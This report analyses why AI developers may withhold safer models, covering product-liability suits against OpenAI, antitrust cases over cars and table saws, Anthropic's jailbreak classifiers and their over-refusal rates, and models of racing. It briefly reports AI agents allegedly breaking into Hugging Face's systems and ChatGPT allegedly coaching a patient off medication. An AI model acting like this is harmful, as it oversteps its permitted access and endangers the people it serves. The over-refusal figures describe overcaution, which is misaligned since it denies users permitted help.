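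OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its California filings. In October 2026, in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

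In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to pause another suit that includes strict-liability claims, Courthouse News reported. His decision concerned the suit's overlap with a similar state case and did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* still described the families as finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

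### What plaintiffs cite as the safer design

In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI. The lawyers discussed eight of the cases when they requested consolidation, and five of those were wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

One of them is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought after his suicide. They argue that OpenAI already had safeguards that could have protected him. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, ChatGPT automatically refused certain requests, such as those involving copyright violations, and OpenAI could shut down chats that became too dangerous. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, similarly say that OpenAI had the technical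 means to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

The parents of Bowen Wan make the comparison in more detail in their lawsuit against OpenAI. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, allegedly planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine. Her parents' lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, which makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but lets users override its guidance against regulated medical advice. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI had not yet answered these allegations in court.

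Published accounts of the three complaints mention neither a competitor's chatbot nor a newer OpenAI model as the feasible safer design, though the full documents, one of which is 98 pages long, may include such a comparison. Existing safeguards are sensible evidence for the plaintiffs to use. Rule 407 and its state versions do not exclude evidence of a feature that predates the injury, and OpenAI can hardly claim that it was unable to build something it had already built. OpenAI also could not have avoided this evidence by withholding a safer model, because the evidence comes from the product it was selling.

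The comparison is weak in one respect, because recognising copyrighted lyrics is probably easier than telling a suicidal teenager from someone writing a novel about one. The National Law Review raises a related difficulty, quoting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that developers cannot say precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does. If so, a plaintiff will struggle to identify which part of the design should have been different.

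A newer model that handled the same conversations better would avoid some of these problems, and plaintiffs may cite one as the cases proceed. The less flattering GPT-5 had been out for about six months when Wan died, so Rule 407 would not exclude its release as evidence in federal court. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after her death, and a court applying the federal rule would probably treat that removal as a later repair.

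OpenAI's public response doesn't suggest that it much fears an implied admission. According to Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, the company said that Wan had used an older version and that newer models were better at recognising emergencies. A company afraid of the comparison would have avoided making it. OpenAI's lawyers may be more careful in court. In the Raine case, they blamed the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, much as cigarette makers habitually blamed smokers.

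The published accounts of these lawsuits mention no document showing that an AI developer delayed a safety improvement for fear of admitting a defect. This is only weak evidence that no such document exists, since the memos in which Reynolds's lawyers analysed the same problem stayed confidential until litigation forced their release.

### Risks that developers publish themselves

The implied-admission argument applies best to a company that denies the hazard. In 1954 the cigarette companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and they held that position for about forty years. Selling a safer cigarette would have contradicted it. AI developers, by contrast, describe many of their models' dangers in system cards. If a developer has already disclosed a hazard, releasing a model that reduces it admits little new.

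A developer that publishes risks can have its admissions used against it in court. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI and used the company's own admissions about an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). But their main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) likewise describes the suits as accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. A developer that kept quiet about a hazard to avoid admitting it would make this kind of accusation easier to prove.

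Disclosure may also help a developer defend itself. Givelber writes that the cigarette companies believed tort law punished them for knowledge they did not share with customers, and the warnings on the packet later became one of their best defences. A system card is a much weaker warning, because every smoker handles the packet but few teenagers will read a long technical report. A card that discusses hacking in detail also doesn't warn users about harmful medical advice.

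If a system card shows that a new model gives fewer dangerous answers than the previous one, plaintiffs have a dated measurement of the improvement, which they can use to argue that a fix was feasible. Developers still publish these comparisons when they release new models, so they seem to expect the benefit of advertising the improvement to outweigh the harm of a lawyer quoting it.

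## Agreements among competitors not to offer safer products

Brown & Williamson allegedly used a threat to keep Liggett's safer cigarette off the market. Competitors can also agree not to offer a safer product. Courts and regulators have examined two suspected agreements of this kind over car exhaust and one over table saws.

### Three situations that look the same

Suppose two AI developers have each finished a filter that blocks dangerous medical advice, and neither turns it on. They may have agreed to leave the filters off. Each may have decided separately that its filter makes too many mistakes. Or each may want to turn its filter on but fear losing users to the other. The chatbots look the same to an outsider in all three cases, but only the agreement breaks competition law.

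Developers benefit from agreeing to leave the filter off mainly when customers want the filter. Suppose the filter costs each developer as much as losing 2 users in every 100, and a developer that has it takes 5 users in every 100 from one that doesn't. A developer that turns it on alone comes out 3 ahead, while its rival falls 5 behind. The rival then does better to copy the filter and be only 2 behind. Both developers end up 2 behind where they started, and their users have a safer chatbot. The developers could have avoided this loss by promising each other to leave the filter off.

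If the filter instead drives users away, like the safer chatbot in the earlier example of one laboratory with two versions, each developer leaves it off on its own. The two would need an agreement only to turn it on. Proof of a conspiracy against a safeguard is therefore some evidence that the companies expected it to attract customers, or at least expected to be worse off if a competitor had it and they didn't.

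### What a court has to see

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made what the Supreme Court calls a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". It isn't enough that they all did the same thing, even if each knew what the others were doing and took it into account, according to the Fourth Circuit's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc.* (2015), the appeal ruling in the table-saw case. Companies in one market often reach the same decision independently because they face similar costs and customers.

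Plaintiffs therefore need further evidence, which lawyers call "plus factors". The Fourth Circuit looked at whether the companies had a common motive, met or telephoned each other, controlled most of the market, tried to avoid leaving written records, or changed course abruptly without explanation. It weighed these facts together, since a trade-association meeting is weak evidence by itself.

A plaintiff also needs more proof as the case goes on. To get past the first stage, it only has to describe facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. To reach a trial, it needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that each company acted alone. A ruling that a conspiracy claim may proceed therefore does not mean the court has found that a conspiracy existed.

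### American car makers and smog

In the 1960s the US government encouraged car makers to cooperate on devices that reduce air pollution. The Justice Department later decided that they had used this cooperation to slow the devices' development. It sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, and accused them of "hindering and delaying" the technology as far back as 1953, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

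The government alleged that the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing the devices, and in buying other people's patents on them. The patent allegation matters because an outside inventor with a better device can normally offer it to one car maker after another until one wants an advantage over the rest, but cannot do this when the car makers act together.

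The evidence was never presented at a trial. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and did not indict anyone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). After eight months of negotiation, the government and the companies settled the civil suit through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. Several states, counties and cities wanted an admission of liability that they could use in their own suits for damages. The companies refused to settle on those terms, and the judge approved the decree without an admission in October 1969.

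The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary of the same court's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981). In 1981 the Justice Department agreed not to renew it. The judge set that agreement aside because the department had not followed the legally required procedure, which includes explaining the change and asking for public comments. The looser *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) that eventually replaced the decree let the companies do joint research and file joint statements with regulators, but still barred them from conspiring to limit emission control devices or delay their installation.

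A settlement without an admission is modest evidence that the companies did what the government alleged, and weaker evidence that they withheld a particular device that was ready. Plaintiffs in the later private suits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. So nobody established in these proceedings how much sooner cleaner cars would have arrived if the companies had competed.

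### German car makers and the size of a tank

The European case has better evidence, because the companies acknowledged their part in it. A diesel car can remove nitrogen oxides from its exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue, which it carries in a separate tank. If the tank is small and has to last a long distance between refills, the car can inject less AdBlue per kilometre and so removes less of the nitrogen oxides.

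Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated the sizes of their cars' AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also told each other how much AdBlue they assumed an average car would use, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). The agreement let each company expect that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required. Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU competition policy, said that the companies "possessed the technology" to do better but avoided competing on it, as quoted in EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021). She added that buyers lost the chance to choose a less polluting car, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

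The Commission fined Volkswagen €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million. Daimler had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen and BMW received a 20 per cent reduction because the legal theory was new, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). Ashurst, another law firm, notes that the Commission had never found a cartel based on limits to technical development. The Commission had also suspected the companies of restricting competition over particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped that part of the case for lack of evidence.

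BMW disputes how much the agreement affected its cars. It says it consistently fitted tanks well above the agreed sizes, often two per car, and that the Commission recognised this. The Commission could still fine BMW because EU law treats an agreement to limit technical development as illegal regardless of its effects. The size of the fines is therefore a poor guide to how much cleaner the cars would have been without the agreement.

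The case meets the first part of the three-part test, since the companies had the cleaning technology. It probably meets the second part to some extent, because they did not use the technology fully. It doesn't meet the third, because the car makers were not waiting for their competitors to follow. A company that fitted a much bigger tank and advertised cleaner exhaust would have put pressure on the others to do the same, and the agreement protected all of them from this. Their position resembled that of the two developers whose filter attracts users.

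### A saw that stops when it touches a finger

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a safety system for table saws. It detects when a person touches the blade, then stops and retracts it, so the user should get only a small nick. His company, SawStop, offered the system to the major manufacturers for a royalty of about 8 per cent of the wholesale price. Several tested it with good results.

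None of the manufacturers used SawStop's technology. According to SawStop, Ryobi agreed in January 2002 to a licence starting at 3 per cent, but stopped replying when SawStop asked it to correct a minor ambiguity in the contract. Black & Decker offered 1 per cent and wanted SawStop to accept liability for various risks. By June 2002 the main manufacturers had all left the negotiations.

SawStop alleged that the saw manufacturers met in October 2001, alongside the annual gathering of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute, and agreed that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would. They then allegedly chose none. Their alleged motive was to avoid liability under the reasonable-alternative-design test. As long as no big manufacturer sold saws with the brake, all of them could tell juries that it was not viable.

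SawStop had some evidence of this motive. In February 2001 a Black & Decker representative spoke at a meeting of the Defense Research Institute about how lawyers might keep evidence of SawStop out of product-liability trials. SawStop's vice-president attended and took the talk as a call for a boycott, according to the Fourth Circuit's *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018). He was not a neutral listener, but the subject of the talk shows that at least one manufacturer had thought about the liability risk SawStop created.

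The manufacturers also had ordinary reasons to refuse. Nobody had tried the brake in the marketplace, and SawStop itself thought fitting it to all table saws might take until 2008. The brake did not address kickback, another common cause of injury, and at least one person in the industry worried that users would neglect other safety features. One manufacturer, S-B Power Tool, broke off its talks in September 2001, a month before the alleged agreement, so that company, at least, seems to have decided on its own.

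SawStop sued in 2014. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 2015 the Fourth Circuit revived the boycott claim by two votes to one. The majority found the complaint plausible because it identified the meeting, several attendees and the vote they took. The majority stressed that it was not endorsing the claim, since at that stage it had to assume SawStop's allegations were true.

The court rejected SawStop's separate claims about safety standards. In December 2002 Gass had asked Underwriters Laboratories, a private standards body, to require the brake on every table saw. The proposal failed, and SawStop alleged that the manufacturers had voted as a bloc to defeat it. The majority considered the manufacturers' conduct only ordinary participation in setting standards.

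SawStop lost the case for good in 2018 because it had sued too late. The law gave it four years, and the court held that it had known enough to sue by 2003 at the latest. Gass had told a newspaper in 2004 that saw makers were "colluding", and a law firm had warned him about the deadline in 2006. No court decided whether the boycott had happened. The 2018 ruling describes a vote at the Institute's 2001 meeting as a decision to pool test data and jointly develop a rival finger-sensing system. This is less damning than a promise to refuse licences, because companies can legally do research together.

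If the manufacturers did discuss an all-or-nothing choice, they were at least considering whether to adopt the brake together. That would be closer to the third part of the test than anything in the two car cases. But the account comes from the company that lost the business, and even according to that company, the manufacturers turned down the chance to adopt the brake together.

A federal rule could have forced the manufacturers to adopt the technology. According to the Fourth Circuit, a Black & Decker official warned Gass in October 2000 that the industry would "get together and squish" SawStop if it asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission for such a rule. The Commission proposed a rule in 2017 that would in practice have required this kind of protection, but had not adopted it by the end of 2024. SawStop started making its own saws in 2004, but they accounted for less than 1 per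 cent of US table-saw sales.

### Looking for such an agreement in AI

Searches found no court ruling, regulator's decision or leaked document that records an agreement among AI developers to hold back a safer model. This is only weak evidence that no agreement exists. The German car makers colluded for five years, and the Commission learned of it from one of them.

Some of the plus factors are present in AI. A few companies make the most capable models, their employees talk to each other, and the companies may share the table-saw makers' motive. But these facts would be just as true of companies that had agreed on nothing, and a court would first look for evidence that the developers had behaved alike. They have behaved differently on text watermarks, which Anthropic chose to apply worldwide and OpenAI did not. This difference makes an agreement to withhold watermarks unlikely, though the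 companies could still have agreed on something else.

The evidence that developers fear moving first is much better. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in 2026 for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They were mainly asking for restraint with dangerous models, not for the release of safer ones, but the same pressure could make a developer leave out a safeguard that drives users away. If every developer did so for this reason, without consulting the others, that would be legal.

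### When the agreement would make products safer

Developers that are afraid to add a safeguard before their competitors do could agree to add it together, but competition law may stop them. Suppose the three leading developers promise each other not to release their next models until all three have a certain safeguard. Their customers would wait longer for better models, and the developers would face less pressure to cut prices. A court could see this as competitors agreeing to restrict what they sell.

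An agreement among competitors may be illegal even if they say it is for safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court would not consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. EU law is more permissive. Article 101(3) of the EU treaty allows a restrictive agreement that promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as the restriction is necessary and does not eliminate competition.

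The car case also shows which kinds of cooperation a regulator may tolerate. On the day of the decision, the European Commission's competition department sent a letter listing eight joint activities by the car makers that it saw no reason to investigate further. For example, the car makers had developed a common software platform for dosing AdBlue and standardised the tank opening so that drivers could use any bottle or pump. They had also written joint quality requirements for parts, which the department accepted because these were minimums and each company could demand more. They could also prepare a common position on future emissions laws, provided they did not use the discussions to coordinate what they sold.

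The letter gives the department's view of one industry and doesn't bind anyone in AI. But if regulators reasoned the same way, developers could probably build a shared test for dangerous medical advice, or a common format for detecting each other's watermarks. They could perhaps also recommend a minimum standard for filters that each company was free to exceed. Telling each other which safeguards their next models will lack would be riskier, because it resembles the car makers' exchange of figures on AdBlue. A joint pause would be riskier still, since it directly limits what each company sells and when.

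OpenAI's early proposals mostly avoided restricting competition. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), published by OpenAI, argued that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete" but by taking precautions, which they are more likely to do if they expect competitors to do the same. It recommended joint research, more openness to outside scrutiny and incentives to meet high safety standards. Axios reported that by 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to White House officials about the need to slow development. If companies arranged such a slowdown privately, it would look much more like ceasing to compete.

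Altman and the petition's signers both turned to the government, which avoids much of the legal problem. Companies can generally lobby together for a law, and a developer that delays a model because the law requires it is not conspiring with anyone. A common rule also removes the fear of moving first. OpenAI gives the example of lead-free solder, which the EU requires in electronics. A manufacturer that switches has little to fear from a competitor that keeps using lead, because the competitor can't sell in the EU. But governments may need years to negotiate an international framework, and developers may release several generations of models in the meantime.

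Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from competition law, at least in part. It has done something similar for joint research. Companies that notify the government of a research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act face ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit over it. The table-saw makers used this law to announce their joint project in 2003. An exemption for AI safeguards would let developers act within weeks. It would make the most sense in the market the petitioners describe, where competition puts the safer company at a disadvantage and a ban on agreements does little to protect users.

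The main argument against an antitrust exemption is that the companies would have a strong say in what counts as safety. The US government approved of American car makers working together on pollution control, but later accused them of using that cooperation to delay pollution-control devices. SawStop called the table-saw makers' joint project a "smokescreen" to keep regulators away. Large AI developers might likewise agree on a safeguard that smaller competitors can't afford, or agree to a pause in the name of safety when they only want a break from the expense of competing.

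A narrow exemption could reduce these risks by covering only minimum safeguards that any developer may exceed, and by requiring the companies to show their agreements to a regulator. The 1982 judgment against the American car makers worked somewhat like this. It allowed joint research but made the companies file certain agreements with the Justice Department, and it kept the ban on agreements to delay pollution devices. An exemption for a joint pause would have to permit delay, so the regulator would need enough technical knowledge to check that the companies were holding back a dangerous model and not a safer one.

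## What a developer loses when it releases a safer model alone

Without an agreement among competitors, each developer must decide alone whether to release a safeguard. The first to release one pays for it whether or not its competitors follow, and may also lose customers to those that don't. AI researchers call what a developer gives up to make a model safer the safety tax, or alignment tax. Many use the term only for the ability a model loses in safety training. But a developer deciding whether to release a safer model must also consider the computing bill, the delay, the harmless requests the model will refuse, and the users who will like it less.

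### Computing costs and wrongly refused requests

Anthropic has published unusually precise figures on the drawbacks of its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Each classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages or Claude's answers and stops the exchange if it seems to help with something like making a chemical weapon. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics.

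Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Claude refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test with these filters, against 14 per cent without them. The filters also increased the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7 per cent, and Claude refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, or about 3,800 more requests in every million. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that such refusals frustrate users. An earlier prototype needed even more computing and refused more ordinary requests, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

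A year later the company had a version that needed much less computing, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than the old filters but took about 50 per cent more computing to run. They then put a probe in front of it, a check that adds almost no computing because it uses numbers Claude already computes while writing its answer. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a check that needs more computing. The final system needs about one-fortieth of the extra computing required by the classifier they started with, and in a trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests.

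Based on these figures, if the old filters added 23.7 per cent to the cost of answering requests, the new ones add roughly 1 per cent. The estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the two systems on different Claude models. A developer that spends $100 million a year answering requests would pay about $24 million more with the old filters and about $1 million more with the new ones.

Anthropic's own researchers changed their minds about whether the first version of its filters was practical to deploy. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues described it as practical. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that version, wrote that its drawbacks had limited its "deployment viability". A developer's claim that a safeguard is practical or impractical may partly reflect which alternatives it has at the time.

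Developers lose little by using the new filters, partly because the filters cover only weapons that can kill thousands of people, which few customers ask about. A filter for harmful medical advice would have to judge far more ordinary requests and would probably make more mistakes, so the 0.05 per cent figure is a poor guide to what developers would lose by adding other safeguards.

### Lost ability

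Safety training can also make a model less capable. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on a new training method, defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. A model that solved 80 per cent of a set of mathematics problems before the training and 76 per cent afterwards would have a safety tax of 4 percentage points.

*Safety Tax* (2025) measured how safety training affects the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training the models to reason had made them less safe. Further training on safety examples restored their safety but lowered their accuracy on all three reasoning tests. Training on flat refusals made the models safer than training on examples that reasoned through the request, but it also lowered their accuracy more.

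*Safety Tax* says the trade-off seems unavoidable, but only for models that learn reasoning first and safety second. Other researchers have since reduced the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one group freezes the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while training the rest on safety, and that another found that safety examples with shorter reasoning do less damage. *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate difficulty, rewards the model for answers that a program can check, and reports that this improves safety without reducing general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a slight loss remained with the earlier methods it reviews.

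This evidence does not show how much ability a commercial developer gives up. Large developers can mix safety examples into training from the start and adjust the mixture many times, whereas an academic team usually adds safety training to a model that someone else has finished. The loss of ability may therefore be smaller in a commercial product.

### Delay and lost users

Published measurements of delay are much harder to find than measurements of computing cost, and the existing work on delay is mostly theoretical. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, Qi (2026) analyzes a scenario in which two developers each choose a release date. A model becomes better and less harmful the longer its developer works on it, but whoever releases first takes more than half the market. Both developers would like to wait, but neither can trust the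 other to do so.

In Qi's formulas, a small advantage from releasing first can make developers release much earlier. Suppose that the first developer to release gets 60 per cent of the market, that future profits lose value at 10 per cent a year, and that the gap between the model and its best possible quality closes at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, so that improvement slows as the gap narrows. With these invented values, a developer without a rival would release after about 2.4 years, at 91 per cent of the best possible quality. Two rivals would release after less than nine months, at 51 per cent.

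Qi also finds that a mandatory waiting period makes released models worse, because developers rush to finish so the wait can start sooner. This result depends on the assumption that a developer stops improving its model while it waits. A minimum quality standard works better in Qi's analysis, since a developer gains nothing by declaring an unfinished product ready.

A developer can reduce the cost of delay by selling to some customers early. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory whose new AI helps people find weaknesses in software. If the laboratory gives defenders access first, they can repair their software before attackers have the same tool. The laboratory weighs this benefit against the income it loses while the public waits. In the paper's calculations, a head start for defenders does better than either immediate release or no release, but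 the estimates of what each side can do with the AI come from a panel of language models.

Lower user satisfaction is the part of the safety tax most likely to depend on what competitors do. OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users about how they would react to a watermark. Many people also prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Better engineering can make a filter cheaper or more accurate, but it can't do much to satisfy a user who dislikes what the safeguard is meant to do.

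### When releasing alone pays

A simple condition combines these costs with the behaviour of competitors. Let *L* be the harm-related loss that a developer avoids by releasing the safer version, such as lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. Let *S* be the profit it loses if rivals do not follow, and *p* the chance that they do. *C* is the added cost of the safeguard, and *A* is the cost of implied admission, meaning the help that the safer version gives to people suing over the older one. A developer that cares only about its own profit should release the safer version if

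*L* > (1 − *p*)*S* + *C* + *A*.

Suppose, with invented values in millions of dollars, that *L* is 4, *S* is 6 and *C* is 1. If implied admission costs nothing, the developer should release the safer version when it thinks rivals are more than 50 per cent likely to follow. If implied admission costs 2, that chance must exceed about 83 per cent. A rule that binds every company sets *p* to 1, which removes the loss to rivals. The developer then releases the safer version in both cases, because the remaining costs of 1 or 3 are less than 4.

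Competition keeps the safer version off the market when *L* is larger than *C* + *A* but smaller than the whole right-hand side. This meets the third part of the three-part test. With the values above, an admission cost of 2 and a 60 per cent chance that rivals follow, releasing alone would cost 5.4 to avoid a loss of 4. If rivals were certain to follow, releasing the safer version would cost 3. If the admission cost were 5 instead, the developer would withhold the safer version whatever its rivals did.

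Cheaper safeguards help but may not be enough. Even if engineers reduced *C* from 1 to zero and the implied admission did the developer no harm, the developer would still need to believe that rivals were more than 33 per cent likely to follow. That is harder to believe when there are several rivals. If three rivals are each 80 per cent likely to follow, independently of each other, the chance that all three will is only 51 per cent.

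*L* counts only the developer's own losses, so it excludes injuries to people who never sue or complain. A release that is bad for the developer may therefore be good for everyone else. The condition also treats release as all or nothing, but a developer can release a safeguard in only one region or to one group of users, which reduces both its losses and the benefit.

*S* can also be negative, as in the earlier example of a filter that attracts customers. A developer with such a safeguard should hope that its competitors do not follow.

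Rivals may also follow late, which would limit the developer's loss. If *S* is the loss over a year, a developer whose rivals follow after three months loses about 1.5 instead of 6. With *C* at 1 and no admission cost, releasing first would then be worthwhile even if the developer knew that nobody would follow sooner. *p* may also change once the developer acts. Rivals that were unwilling to try a safeguard may copy it after seeing that few users left, or they may advertise that their own product doesn't have it.

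### What makes rivals follow

Most research on how AI developers respond to each other is about races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The danger also rises when the teams know more about each other, probably because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that cutting corners could put it in front.

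Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in a 2019 paper on cooperation, which OpenAI summarised, that companies normally want to make safe products because few people would buy a car without working brakes. This incentive weakens when regulation is weak and a company expects a competitor to reach the market first. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, lose little when another company skips a precaution, and would gain little by skipping it themselves. For example, a manufacturer of USB connectors has no reason to abandon the common standard, because its connectors would no longer fit most devices.

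Shared harm can also lead competitors to cooperate. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the American nuclear industry created and paid for its own inspection body, because an accident at one plant damaged public trust in all of them. In the release condition, trust raises *p*, and a common standard can reduce *S*. The paper does not estimate how large these effects would be among AI developers.

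In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total budget is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

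In the model of AI competition, a firm can sometimes benefit by committing to a slower and safer course. If rivals believe the commitment, they have less reason to hurry and should slow down as well, as UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains. Convincing them is difficult because once they slow down, the firm has a good opportunity to speed up again. In the model, AI companies also have a self-interested reason to ask for regulation.

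*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether developers can slow down without a law. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily in the background at speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β, so both earn more when they advance together.

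Consider two firms that are level with each other and with safety research. They can race, or they can advance only as fast as safety research does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Both firms do better by pacing together than by racing together if the effective risk of disaster per year is greater than

(1 − *g*)(α − β),

which is the profit growth they give up by going slower. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and that safety research moves at 60 per cent of top speed. Pacing firms would then see their profits grow by 6 per cent a year. They give up 4 percentage points of growth, which is worthwhile if racing carries a yearly disaster risk above 4 per cent.

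But each firm might earn more by pulling ahead while the other paces. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for strategies that neither firm would abandon. When risk is low, the firms race, and when it is high, they pace even without a law. At intermediate risk, either outcome is stable, and the firms may race simply because each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

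Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm that can develop an AI system internally for months before anyone sees it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, probably because their teams choose only once. Knowing more only helps each team decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding to each other, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and the rival may hold back because it expects this.

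Competition can also make products safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), one developer supplies a language model to several businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake. Safety training reduces such mistakes and lowers the agency's costs, which lets it take business from its competitors. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The developer may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what the agencies gain from its safety work.

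This more optimistic result assumes that errors are everyday ones, not catastrophes, and that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful. These assumptions remove most of the conflict between making a product safer and making one that customers prefer. The main version of Tsoy's model also has only one developer, so it provides little evidence about whether a second would follow. The result does suggest that a safer chatbot may be easier to sell to businesses that lose money from its mistakes than to people who use it for companionship.

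### A race played for money

Most of these conclusions come from mathematics rather than from observing people's decisions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing against one other.

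In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player who chose Unsafe also earned 2.4 units of the game's currency that round if the opponent chose Safe and 2 if the opponent chose Unsafe. A player who chose Safe earned 1 and 0.6 in the same two cases. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, or the two companies split the prize if they were level.

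At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The loser did not face this risk.

Participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, contrary to what the researchers had predicted before collecting data. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. They did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent group, but the researchers added this group after seeing the first results.

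The payoffs may help explain why the higher risk made no difference, since a little Unsafe play was very profitable in both groups. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe for a single round, that player wins and, without a setback, collects 110.4 units. In the group with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one Unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units. In the 60 per cent group, the player can expect about 103.

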